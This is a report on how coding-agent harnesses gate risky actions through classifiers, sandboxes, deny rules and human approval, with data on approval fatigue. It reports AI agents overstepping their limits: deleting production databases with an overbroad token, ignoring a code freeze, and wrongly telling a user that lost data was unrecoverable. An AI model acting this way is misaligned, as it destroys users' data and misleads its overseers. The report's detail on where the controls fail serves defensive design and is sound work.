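Most code changes do nothing until someone releases them, which leaves time for tests and review. Changes to infrastructure, build pipelines, access rights and live data leave less time, and some of the damage they cause is permanent. For example, a coding agent that holds the keys to a company's servers can damage those servers with a single command.

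Much of the default block list for Claude Code's auto mode therefore concerns these four targets. The exemption for ordinary edits also covers files that describe infrastructure, so Anthropic's classifier acts later, when the agent commits a change, pushes it, or runs a command that affects a live system.

| Target | What auto mode blocks at the commit or push | What it blocks when a command runs |
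| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Infrastructure as code | A change that widens what a deployment exposes | Destroying managed resources; applying changes to an area the organisation has marked as protected |
| Pipeline files | A workflow that sends a secret to a new destination | Disabling the pipeline's checks; merging without human approval |
| Access rights and secrets | Secrets going into a public repository | Granting access to a cloud account or repository; changing stored secrets |
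| Production data and deployments | No fixed block, but the classifier judges pushes to branches with names like "production" individually | Deployments, changes to a live database's structure, mass deletion in cloud storage |

The user can clear many of these blocks by asking for the specific effect.

### Editing, planning and applying

Infrastructure as code separates writing a change from making it. In Terraform, a widely used tool, a developer first edits text files that describe the servers, networks and databases that should exist. Editing these files doesn't affect anything that is running. The plan command then compares the files with what exists and lists what Terraform would create, change or delete. The apply command makes those changes. The destroy command deletes everything Terraform manages in the project.

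Terraform tracks what exists in a state file, which links each entry in the configuration to a real server or database. If the state file changes, the same command can do very different things, and one engineer lost a live database that way.

Alexey Grigorev, who ran the course platform for DataTalks.Club, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move another website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. He added the site to the Terraform project that already managed the course platform, to save perhaps $5–10 a month, although Claude had advised him to keep the two separate.

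Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform behaved as if nothing existed. When the agent ran plan and apply, Terraform began creating a second copy of the infrastructure. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and cancelled the command, but Terraform had already created some of them. He told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those.

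Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed the agent to it. The agent unpacked the folder, which replaced the current state file with the old one. It then said that `terraform destroy` would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one by one, and Grigorev let it go ahead. But the state file now listed the real course platform, so Terraform destroyed the platform's database, network and servers.

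The database held two and a half years of students' work, and its automatic backups disappeared with it. AWS support staff found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account, and restored the database about 24 hours after the deletion.

Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small set-up mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the deletion also happened because someone let a destructive command run without checking what it would delete. Reading Terraform's output had already exposed one error that evening. Grigorev blames himself for letting the agent run plan, apply and destroy. He now reads every plan, runs the commands himself, keeps the state file in shared storage and has backups that Terraform doesn't manage.

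Auto mode's default rules hold infrastructure changes at the same point, when a command is about to carry them out. The classifier blocks the destroy command in Terraform and three similar tools, as well as any apply command whose plan would destroy something. Some teams apply infrastructure changes by posting a comment such as "atlantis apply" on a pull request. The classifier also blocks the agent from posting these comments, because they work as commands.

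### Workflow files and GitHub's own agent

Pipeline files have no separate apply step. On GitHub Actions, a push can start a workflow, so pushing an edited workflow file can be enough to run the new commands.

Commands run in a build pipeline may have access to the tokens the pipeline needs to publish a package or deploy a website. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that by default everything in a GitHub Action runs in the same trust domain, with no barrier between its parts. A bug or planted instructions could lead an agent working there to read login secrets and contact any server.

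Auto mode checks workflow changes when the agent commits or pushes them. It blocks the change if a workflow or deployment setting would give a secret to a destination that doesn't already receive it. The check applies on every branch, even if the push wouldn't start the pipeline. To clear the block, the user has to name what the change would do when it runs, not just tell the agent to push.

Anthropic has changed Claude Code's rules for pushes to focus on what a push would do instead of where it goes. Earlier versions blocked any direct push to a repository's main branch. Current versions allow such pushes but check their content, and they check pushes to any branch for leaked secrets.

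GitHub lets its own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent, push changes, but by default the repository's workflows don't run on them until a person approves the run. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) compares this to how open-source projects treat outside contributors. GitHub advises the person to inspect the changes before approving, especially any edits in the workflow folder.

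Other limits reduce what the agent can reach before anyone approves a run. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* says that the agent can push only to branches whose names begin with "copilot/", and that whoever approves the workflows needs write access to the repository. GitHub also keeps the pipeline's ordinary secrets out of the agent's sessions, so a company that wants the agent to use a credential has to store it among the secrets meant for agents.

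The approval step slows work down because nobody learns whether the tests pass until someone gives approval. Since March 2026, repository administrators have been able to turn the step off. GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

### Pull requests that mix code and infrastructure

An approval step helps only if someone reads the change. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (Soualhi and Suleiman, 2026) studied how people handle pull requests that change both application code and deployment files (workflows, container settings, infrastructure as code and automation scripts).

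The study covers 26,999 pull requests merged in June and July 2025, all in GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. AIDev, the larger of its two collections, contributed 21,855 pull requests by agents. MOSAIC-3M contributed 2,570 by agents and 2,574 by people. Mixed pull requests were rare, making up about 4.5% of the agents' pull requests in each collection and 3.3% of people's. More than 70% of the agents' mixed pull requests touched pipeline files, and fewer than 10% touched infrastructure as code.

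Mixed pull requests tend to be larger, so a simple comparison would confuse the effect of deployment files with the effect of size. Soualhi and Suleiman therefore paired mixed pull requests with ones that changed only application code. Both had to come from the same agent and match in programming language, part of the project and whether they changed tests. They also had to contain a similar number of application files. The researchers then estimated how deployment files affect $T$, the time from opening a pull request to merging it, with a model of this form:

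$$\log T = \beta_0 + \beta_1 D + \gamma^{\top}x + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{time ratio} = e^{\beta_1}$$

$D$ is 1 for a mixed pull request and 0 otherwise. The term $x$ covers other measured differences, such as the number of changed lines and the project's popularity, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining variation. A time ratio of 2 means merging takes twice as long.

| Agents' pull requests | AIDev | MOSAIC-3M |
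| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Matched pairs | 687 | 80 |
| Median time to merge, code only | 3.47 hours | 2.93 hours |
| Median time to merge, mixed | 16.60 hours | 2.21 hours |
| Time ratio (95% confidence interval) | 3.24 (2.55–4.12) | 0.79 (0.38–1.67) |
| No comment or review from anyone else, code only | 47.2% | 42.5% |
| No comment or review from anyone else, mixed | 43.1% | 56.2% |

The delay in AIDev came mainly from pipeline files (time ratio 3.83) and infrastructure as code (2.73). MOSAIC-3M showed no significant delay, though 80 pairs are too few to rule one out. The 13-hour gap between the medians in AIDev overstates the typical difference, because in half of the pairs the mixed pull request took at most 0.84 hours longer than its partner.

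In the matched groups from MOSAIC-3M, other people formally reviewed 73.4% of the mixed pull requests written by people, but only 36.2% of those written by agents. It isn't clear that deployment files attract extra attention to an agent's work. In AIDev, agents' pull requests were slightly less likely to be merged without outside comment or review if they included deployment files. In MOSAIC-3M, they seemed more likely to be, but that result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

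One possible explanation is that project owners use agents themselves and merge the results without asking anyone. Soualhi and Suleiman therefore looked separately at pull requests of all kinds from contributors without write access. Among these, 82.7% of people's pull requests and 63.6% of agents' received outside review. The study reports that the odds of review were 63.7% lower for agents after adjusting for size and other factors. Odds are the reviewed share divided by the unreviewed share, which is why this figure looks larger than the 19-point gap.

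Soualhi and Suleiman say the silent merges bypass human inspection, but their data don't establish this, because a merge counts as silent even if a developer read the agent's change and merged it without commenting. Half of the silent mixed merges took about 30 minutes or less, which is enough time to read a small change. But they are right that a passing test means less if the pull request also edits the workflow that runs the tests.

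The study calls its analysis causal, but matching can't remove unrecorded differences, such as how urgent or difficult a task was. It also leaves out unmerged pull requests, so it can't show how often reviewers rejected bad changes. Codex wrote more than three quarters of the AIDev sample, partly because the collection lacked file lists for 94.5% of Claude Code's pull requests. The agents are more than a year old, and company projects may have stricter rules than open-source ones. Soualhi and Suleiman recommend requiring human approval for changes to deployment folders, which code-owner rules can enforce.

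### Access rights and secrets

Access rights limit how much damage any of these mistakes can do. Cloud providers manage them through identity and access management (IAM), the rules on which person or program may do what. A command that grants access takes effect without a merge or deployment. Whoever receives the access may use it before anyone notices, and revoking it later doesn't undo what they did.

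Auto mode blocks commands that would grant IAM or repository permissions. It also blocks the agent from writing to a secret manager, which stores passwords and keys. The agent can't change DNS records, which direct a web address to a server, or TLS certificates, which prove a server's identity. A wrong DNS record can take a website offline, and other computers may keep using it for a while after someone corrects it.

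Agents also need credentials for ordinary work, so a complete ban on using them would stop many tasks. Auto mode lets the agent read a .env file and send a credential from that file to the service the credential belongs to. It blocks the agent from printing a live credential in the conversation or a file, and from reading credentials that belong to the host machine rather than to the task.

In April 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent used a token that gave it far more access than its task required. Railway hosted the database. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, said the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6.

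In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's account of an agent that deleted a database without being asked to. While trying to fix something unrelated, the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live data.

The token covered the whole Railway account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but it admits that the broadest one was the easiest to create. It also admits that its API deleted the volume immediately, while a deletion on its website could be cancelled within 48 hours. The deletion made the backups look unavailable too. Railway recovered all the data after an outage that lasted 30 hours, according to Computing, and added the 48-hour delay to the API.

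The model was Anthropic's, but it was running in Cursor, so Claude Code's rules didn't apply. Railway's delay protects the data whichever harness an agent uses, and also when a person or script makes the same mistake. Abdelwahab is defending his company's product, but his account is credible where he admits Railway's faults.

Access rights were also central to an earlier incident at Amazon, though the public accounts conflict. In December 2025, an interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud. PC Gamer relays a Financial Times report in which unnamed sources said the interruption lasted 13 hours and that an AI agent caused it by deciding to "delete and recreate the environment".

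Amazon called the newspaper's report inaccurate and blamed user error, specifically a role with misconfigured access. It said the interruption affected one service in one region and that no customers had asked about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon and the newspaper disagree about whether the agent was to blame, but an agent can delete an environment only if its role allows that. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, with or without an agent.

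### Production data and deployments

Deployments take effect when they run, and so do migrations, which change the structure of a database. A team can often recover from a faulty program by deploying the previous version, but a migration that removes a column also removes the data in it.

By default, auto mode blocks production deployments, migrations, and changes to production feature flags (the switches that turn functions on or off for customers). The user must have named a database or similar data store before the agent can delete it, unless the agent created it during the session.

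In July 2025, Replit, whose coding agent can build and run apps, did not separate test data from live data. Fortune (2025) reported that month that the agent had deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin said he had put the project under a code freeze, which was supposed to prevent any changes to the live system.

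The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the app was a demo, though it contained real data, and that Lemkin had lost around 100 hours of work. When he questioned the agent, it said it had panicked. A model's later explanation is poor evidence of why it acted, and this agent had also been wrong about the backup.

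Replit's coding agent was able to delete an app's live data because Replit used the same database for previewing, testing and running the app. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "Unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. He announced separate databases for development and production, better recovery tools and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

According to Replit, a published app now gets its own production database. If the agent adds or deletes tables or columns in the development database, those changes reach production when the user publishes the app. A user who decides to publish is therefore also approving any changes to the structure of the production database.

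Claude Code has a documented way to handle instructions like Lemkin's freeze. If the user writes "wait until I review before deploying", the classifier blocks deployments until the user lifts the restriction. The agent can't lift it by deciding that the review has happened. But the classifier rereads the instruction from the conversation each time, so the restriction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule.

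## How published policies sort actions into tiers

Besides lists of sensitive files, packages and systems, a policy needs an order in which the harness consults them and a default for actions that appear on none of them. Claude Code and Codex both sort actions into three tiers (run freely, review first and refuse), but they use different tests. Claude Code goes mainly by what an action would do and leaves the harder cases to a classifier. Codex goes by where the action takes effect, and requires approval for anything outside the sandbox.

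### Claude Code's order of checks

Claude Code users can write three kinds of rule. An allow rule lets matching actions run, an ask rule makes the harness prompt the user every time, and a deny rule blocks the action. Most rules contain a pattern, so one rule can cover every command that begins with "npm test". The permission mode determines what happens to actions that no rule covers. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in a terminal or VS Code start in auto mode on every plan. Sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law.

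In auto mode, Claude Code takes each action through these steps until one of them settles it:

1. Claude Code applies any allow, ask or deny rule that matches. A few actions need a further check even if an allow rule matches, including writes to protected paths.
2. Reads and edits inside the working folder run, again except for writes to protected paths. The first time the agent uses a file tool to read something outside that folder, Claude Code asks the user whether to permit such reads.
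3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and tasks that the agent wants to hand to another agent.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the harness tells the agent, usually by naming the rule that matched. The agent can then look for a safer way to finish the task.

Anthropic ranks the classifier's own rules in four levels. Hard-deny rules block an action whatever the user has said, and the only built-in one covers leaking data. Soft-deny rules come next and cover actions such as force pushes and production deployments. A listed exception or a user's request for that exact action overrides a soft-deny rule.

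These rules are written as sentences that a model reads, rather than as patterns to match. An organisation can add a description of its own systems, written as if for a new engineer, that names its production servers, the places where it keeps personal data and the infrastructure it wants to protect. Until it does, the classifier relies on rough guesses, such as treating any server with "prod" in its name as sensitive.

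By default, commands that try to delete the user's home folder, the working folder or the root of the file system never reach the classifier. No allow rule can approve them. In a terminal, Claude Code shows the user a prompt with a two-minute countdown and refuses the command if nobody answers. Anthropic warns that this check can miss some commands and doesn't replace a sandbox.

This design makes it easy to treat similar commands differently. The classifier can allow an ordinary push and block a force push, even though both go to the same server with the same credentials. However, each check adds a short delay and depends on a model's judgment. Auto mode relies on version control to undo mistakes in ordinary source files. It also doesn't limit what a command can reach once it runs, which Claude Code's separate sandbox does.

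### Codex's boundary

Codex has three main settings, which OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes separately because users can combine them in different ways.

| Setting | Options |
| :--- | :--- |
| Sandbox mode: what the agent can reach | read-only; workspace-write, which allows changes in the project folder; danger-full-access, which removes the limits |
| Approval policy: when Codex asks | untrusted, before any command not known to be safe; on-request, when the agent needs to leave the sandbox; never |
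| Reviewer: who answers | the user; auto_review, which sends requests to a reviewing agent |

Local work usually combines the workspace-write sandbox mode with on-request approvals and the user as reviewer. The agent can then read files, edit the project and run routine commands without asking, but it has no network access. OpenAI argues that users can trust enforced limits more than the agent's intentions.

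OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes uses for other combinations of sandbox and approval policy. An automated job that only analyses code can use the read-only sandbox and never ask for approval, so it can't change anything and never waits for an answer. A user who wants edits to run without approval but distrusts shell commands can combine the workspace-write sandbox with the untrusted policy.

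Users can also write rules for individual commands. OpenAI's *Rules* gives three outcomes: allow, prompt and forbidden. In Codex, an allow rule lets the command run outside the sandbox without a prompt.

If the user has chosen the reviewing agent, it sorts requests by risk. Low-risk and medium-risk requests can go ahead if the policy permits them. High-risk requests also need sufficient authorisation from the user, and the reviewer always refuses critical ones. According to OpenAI's *权限* (the Chinese edition of its permissions page), desktop app users must enable automatic review or full access in the settings before that option appears in the menu.

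Codex makes one exception to sorting by location. If an external tool labels one of its own functions as destructive, Codex always requires approval for it, even if the tool also labels the function read-only.

With this design, most actions need no judgment, and the outcome doesn't depend on how a model interprets the conversation. But the boundary doesn't separate useful network requests from harmful ones, so a person or the reviewing agent has to judge them. Codex relies on version control to undo mistakes inside the project folder, which may be why it recommends read-only mode for folders without version control.

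### VS Code's permission levels

VS Code has three permission levels for sessions with Microsoft's Copilot harness: Manual permissions (the default), Assisted permissions (a language model screens each call first), and Allow all. Microsoft also offers Autopilot, a mode that approves every tool call, retries after errors, and answers questions that would otherwise stop the work.

The sandbox is a separate setting that still restricts terminal commands under Allow all or Autopilot. VS Code has both of the other products' mechanisms, a model that assesses actions and a boundary that limits them, but the user chooses whether to turn on either.

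Sessions that work in a separate copy of the project always use Allow all. The levels don't apply to Claude or Codex sessions inside VS Code, which have their own modes.

### Six actions under both policies

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug in a project that also contains Terraform files. The user has written no rules of their own. Claude Code is in auto mode, and Codex is running locally with its usual settings.

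| Action | Claude Code | Codex |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Read a source file in the project | It runs | It runs |
| Edit that file | It runs | It runs |
| Change a commit hook in the .git folder | The classifier decides; Anthropic documents no fixed outcome | The folder is read-only, so the change needs approval |
| Install a package that is already in the lockfile | The classifier allows it | The download needs network access, and so approval |
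| Push to the working branch | The classifier allows it unless the content breaks another rule | The push needs network access, and so approval |
| Destroy a cloud resource with Terraform | The classifier blocks it unless the user asked for exactly that | The command needs network access, and so approval |

The two policies agree on the first two actions, which make up much of ordinary programming.

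The commit hook is on a protected path in both products, so neither treats the change as an ordinary edit. Anthropic doesn't say which hook changes the classifier should approve. The classifier would presumably approve a new hook that the user asked for, since its other rules take explicit requests into account.

The policies differ most in the last three rows. Codex's sandbox treats an install, a push and a deletion in the cloud all as attempts to use the network, so a user who approves all three prompts without reading them also approves the deletion. Claude Code's policy separates the three in advance, but the result depends on the classifier recognising each one correctly.

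With automatic review on, Codex would send the last four actions to the reviewing agent. OpenAI says the reviewer should block destructive actions that carry a significant risk of irreversible damage. The manual doesn't give fixed outcomes for the hook, the install and the push, but it describes how the reviewer weighs risk and authorisation.

Where Codex runs also matters. Before the agent starts in Codex's cloud service, a set-up phase with network access installs the project's packages, and the service then removes any secrets that phase needed. The agent works offline unless someone has enabled internet access. The fourth action therefore wouldn't normally come up while the agent is working.

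A rule can change any of these results. For example, a deny rule in Claude Code or a forbidden rule in Codex that matched the Terraform command would block it without a request for approval.

### Willison's objection

*Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) criticized the exemption for packages the project already lists on the day Anthropic announced auto mode. It pointed out that the classifier would allow the standard Python command that installs everything in a requirements file. If that file doesn't pin exact versions, the command can fetch a compromised release of a package the project has used for years. Attackers had published the malicious versions of LiteLLM that same morning.

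Willison is right about what the exemption covers. It protects against wrong package names, because it doesn't let the agent choose a new package. The default rules Willison quoted also required that the agent hadn't edited the manifest during the session, which the short version in Anthropic's current manual doesn't mention. Neither version requires a check that a release is safe.

The objection applies much less to lockfiles, which the exemption also covers, because a lockfile written before the attack would have kept the older version of LiteLLM. A person probably wouldn't have done better than the classifier, since the install command looks the same on the day of an attack as on any other day. A cooldown or a pinned version addresses the problem more directly than another approval would.

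Willison's broader complaint is that auto mode relies on a model, and models don't always give the same answer. He would rather run coding agents in a sandbox that restricts files and network connections deterministically. Such a sandbox would also help against an attack like the one on LiteLLM, because the malware had to find credentials and send them somewhere.

Anthropic accepts that sandboxing is safe but calls it high-maintenance. Someone has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI describe the same trade-off for automatic review, which gives up determinism in order to take the user's intent into account. A sandbox can block or allow all pushes to a given server, but it can't distinguish the pushes the user wanted from those they didn't.

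Codex is closer to Willison's preference because it starts with the sandbox and uses a model only for exceptions. Claude Code users can get something similar by turning on its sandbox and auto mode. Sandboxed commands then have no network access by default. The agent lists the addresses a command needs, the classifier reviews the list along with the command, and Claude Code allows access to those addresses for that command only.

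### Allow lists and block lists

An allow list lets only the listed actions run, while a block list lets everything run except the listed actions. If the list is incomplete, an allow list leaves the agent stuck on something harmless, and a block list lets something dangerous through. The choice depends on which mistake would be worse and how well someone can predict which actions the work will need.

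Allow lists suit build pipelines because pipelines do the same few things every time. Claude Code's dontAsk mode runs only approved actions and a built-in set of harmless ones. In Anthropic's pipeline example, the user pre-approves file reads and one test command. Codex's optional network filter is also an allow list. Once a user turns it on, commands can reach only the outside addresses that someone has added.

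Interactive work is harder to predict, so auto mode relies more on a block list. Anthropic's early account of auto mode mentions more than twenty block rules, and the current manual lists 45 kinds of blocked action. The two counts may not use the same units, but the manual's version notes show additions to the list in at least seven releases. Later entries cover disabling a security test, changing where pushes go and asking a cloud server for its own credentials.

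Auto mode combines a block list with an allow list of trusted destinations. The allow list protects against data leaks to services that nobody thought to block, but it also produces false alarms in companies with many internal systems. Anthropic therefore advises administrators to list their code-hosting organisation and main internal services first.

### Which rule wins

Two rules often match the same action. Suppose a company denies all commands for Amazon's cloud service, and a developer adds a rule that allows one command for listing stored files. In Claude Code the deny rule applies, because the harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and gives no priority to more specific rules. Anthropic says an allow rule therefore can't make an exception to a deny rule, so the company would have to write a narrower deny rule.

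Other systems settle such conflicts differently, and one product can use more than one method.

| Rules | What wins |
| :--- | :--- |
| Claude Code's permission rules | Deny, then ask, then allow |
| Codex's command rules | Forbidden, then prompt, then allow |
| Codex's permission profiles, for files | The more specific path; deny wins if two rules name the same path |
| VS Code's terminal rules | A rule that requires approval beats one that grants it |
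| Docker's agent | Deny, then allow, then ask |

OpenAI's *Permissions*, which covers a beta feature, shows why someone might want a more specific rule to override a broader one. A user can deny access to the whole Documents folder and still let the agent work in one folder inside it. But a forgotten narrow permission can expose part of an area that looks blocked. If deny rules always take precedence, an administrator can be sure that a broad ban holds without reading every other rule.

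Agents also differ in whether an ask rule overrides a matching allow rule. Docker warns that in its agent it doesn't. With an allow rule for all Git commands and an ask rule for pushes, Claude Code would prompt before a push and Docker's agent wouldn't. A team that copies its rules from one agent to another can lose an approval prompt this way without seeing an error.

Hooks and sandboxes add further layers of control. Anthropic explains that a hook in Claude Code can block an action, but the deny and ask rules still apply to any action the hook approves. Claude Code's sandbox has its own file settings, in which permission to read a file overrides a ban on reading it. A University of Vermont guide for staff and students points out that users can therefore widen the sandbox's read access, but can't override a deny rule managed by the administrator. The guide recommends managed deny rules for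 files that Claude should never touch.

VS Code's rules take effect only when the editor checks them. The Copilot harness may approve a read-only or sandboxed command before that check, in which case a rule requiring approval for the command has no effect. Even when such a rule applies, it only triggers a prompt and doesn't forbid the command.

The ranking in Claude Code's classifier gives administrators less control than the permission rules do. A developer can add an exception that overrides one of the organisation's soft-deny rules, because the classifier combines everyone's entries. The classifier ignores entries in the project's settings files, so a downloaded project can't add exceptions.

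### When nobody can answer

Many agents now run overnight or in build pipelines, where an approval request may get no answer. The harness can then wait, block the action or let it run. Waiting is safe but can waste the whole run.

Since version 2.1.302, a Claude Code run started from a script begins in Manual mode unless someone chooses another mode, and the harness denies any call that would have needed approval. To avoid this, a developer has to approve the expected actions beforehand with rules or a hook, or start the run in auto mode. Claude Code also refuses an action if the classifier fails to return a usable verdict.

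Repeated blocks may mean the agent is pursuing something it shouldn't, or that the classifier lacks information about the company's systems. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. A scripted run usually has nobody to prompt, so the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on with the rest of the task. In an early account, Anthropic said the harness would end the run at this point.

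Codex stops sooner, interrupting the coding agent's turn after three refusals in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. If the reviewing agent takes too long, the action doesn't run, but Codex tells the coding agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action was unsafe. After a refusal, Codex instructs the coding agent not to seek the same result another way.

When the approval policy is set to never, Codex does what it can within the sandbox without asking the user for approval. A more detailed policy can automatically reject some kinds of request and still put others to the user.

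VS Code's Autopilot does the opposite, approving the action and continuing. Microsoft advises using it only in projects the user trusts. The sandbox matters more with Autopilot than in the other two products' unattended modes, because most actions have no approval step.

### Instructions in conversation

Users often set limits by telling the agent, for example, "don't push", as Lemkin did with his code freeze. Auto mode's classifier enforces such limits, but a deny rule is stronger, partly because the message can drop out of a long conversation.

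The harness applies deny rules before an action reaches the classifier, so they don't depend on a model finding and interpreting an instruction. Deny rules still apply if a user switches to bypassPermissions, but the classifier no longer runs, so an earlier request such as "don't push" holds only if the agent keeps following it. Administrators can also put deny rules in managed settings, where developers can't remove them.

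An instruction in CLAUDE.md, the project guidance file that Claude Code loads for the agent, falls between the two. The classifier also reads this file, so a line such as "never force push" guides both models without depending on an old message, but each model still has to interpret it.

Deny rules match the text of a command, so they can miss a program that is started in a different form. Anthropic says that a deny rule covers the form Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". A spoken instruction such as "don't push" covers every kind of push, provided the classifier recognises it. Anthropic recommends the sandbox for limits that don't depend on wording or a model's interpretation. For pushes, the server that hosts the code can also enforce branch protection, which restricts who may change a branch.

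Permission given in conversation is also narrow. When a user approves a force push to a named branch, the approval normally covers only that push, and the classifier blocks the next one unless the user said the permission was standing.

### Rules that outlive their purpose

Permissions saved as rules last much longer. When a Claude Code user approves a shell command and chooses "don't ask again", the harness saves a rule for all future sessions in that repository, but an approval for file edits ends with the session. Codex saves approved commands in the user's personal rules file, outside any one project. In VS Code, "Always Allow" remains in effect after a restart, though users can limit an approval to the current session.

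A saved rule may remain in force long after the task that needed it. Permission to run a deployment script makes sense on the day of a release, but six months later the script may do something else, and the rule will still match it. VS Code has a command that clears all saved approvals. Claude Code lists every rule with the file it comes from, but someone has to check the list to find outdated rules.

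Allow rules can also be too broad. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". They also found a settings file that always let the agent start a second copy of Codex without a sandbox or approvals. These users work at the company that makes the tool, so the main cause is probably frequent prompts rather than lack of information.

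OpenAI advises users to approve specific commands, such as the one that runs a project's tests, and to add the folders they need to the sandbox. If routine actions keep needing review, it recommends adjusting the sandbox boundary before teaching the reviewer to approve them.

When a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends rules that allow any shell command, any Python script or any package-manager script, and it restores them when the session leaves auto mode. Without this step, the commands that can do the most damage would bypass the classifier. Anthropic concedes that its list of rules to suspend will always be incomplete. Narrow rules stay in force, but they can still allow a harmful command option that their author didn't foresee. A stricter setting therefore sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier regardless of the allow rules.

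The built-in rules change too. In March 2026, the defaults that Willison quoted blocked any direct push to a repository's default branch because it bypasses pull request review. Version 2.1.203 began to allow routine pushes to that branch, but the classifier still blocked a push that contained sensitive material, hid or misdescribed its changes, brought in content from outside the repository, or avoided a review the user had asked for. Since version 2.1.211, auto mode has allowed pushes to nearly any branch of the working repository, subject to checks on their content.

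The newer policy checks more of what a push contains, and it suits people who work alone and never open pull requests. But a team that had relied on the March default to enforce code review lost that protection with an update. Organisations can avoid such changes by replacing the built-in list with their own, but they then stop receiving new rules. If they forget to copy the built-in rules, they also lose the blocks on force pushes and production deployments.

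Anthropic suggests an ask rule for pushes and new pull requests, to restore human approval for these actions while auto mode handles everything else. The rule matches only the usual form of each command, so a team that requires review of every change also needs branch protection on the server, which applies regardless of what the harness allows.

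## Who answers an escalated request, and how often they are right

Two rates describe how well a person or a reviewing model answers escalated requests. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions a reviewer stops, and the false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions a reviewer lets through. Recall is the share of dangerous actions a reviewer catches, so a false-negative rate of 17% means a recall of 83%.

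Anthropic and OpenAI have both published results on how often their reviewing models are right. For human reviewers, the most commonly quoted figure is the approval rate, which doesn't measure how often they are right.

### What a 93% approval rate shows

When Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026, it reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

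A high approval rate could come from fatigue, or from careful reading if most requests are harmless, which they probably are. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model assessed almost a million tool calls by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. OpenAI's reviewing agent approves about 99% of the requests it gets, and people don't take that rate as evidence that it fails to read them.

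Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of individual requests, according to Anthropic. A user may reject a plan simply because they prefer another design, so this difference doesn't show how many dangerous commands users approve. Measuring that requires knowing in advance which requests are dangerous.

### Tests with a known right answer

Anthropic tested how often people refuse dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. They worked in a prepared environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, since only the displayed text was different. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

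Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue among users of coding agents. Part of the drop could instead come from people who click quickly, since they reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved. It missed 116 commands, and testers blocked six of those, or about 5%. A person checking after auto mode would have raised the number of commands blocked from 937 to 943.

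The testers had nothing at stake, and someone whose own customers' data was at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic also published the result in the article that announced auto mode as the default. But neither point seems likely to reverse a difference as large as 13.6% versus 89%.

People did a good deal better in an experiment outside programming. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan compared three arrangements.

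| Who decided | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| The participant approved or denied every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allowed some actions and escalated the rest to the participant | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The participant's own standing rules, set beforehand | 10.9 | about 40% |

The screening model escalated all seven overreaching actions, but the participants then approved 46% of them. Cutting the number of prompts from 18 to ten did not make people noticeably better at answering the rest.

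Standing rules did worst. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they then approved two thirds of the overreach they were shown. Yan describes a gap between stating a preference and committing to a rule that settles the matter.

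These participants caught about four times as much as Anthropic's testers, partly because each request described its effect in everyday language and the session ended after 18 actions. More than a third of the actions were also overreach, so participants repeatedly saw something to refuse, whereas each of Anthropic's testers saw a single planted command. A developer's day is closer to Anthropic's set-up in that respect. Some of the overreach in Yan's study was also mild. Most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while only about 35% of those who approved each action let it permanently delete an old timesheet. The rates therefore partly reflect which actions people would welcome, not only how closely they read the requests.

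### What developers say they read

Developers describe their own reviewing more favorably. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of a faster tool.

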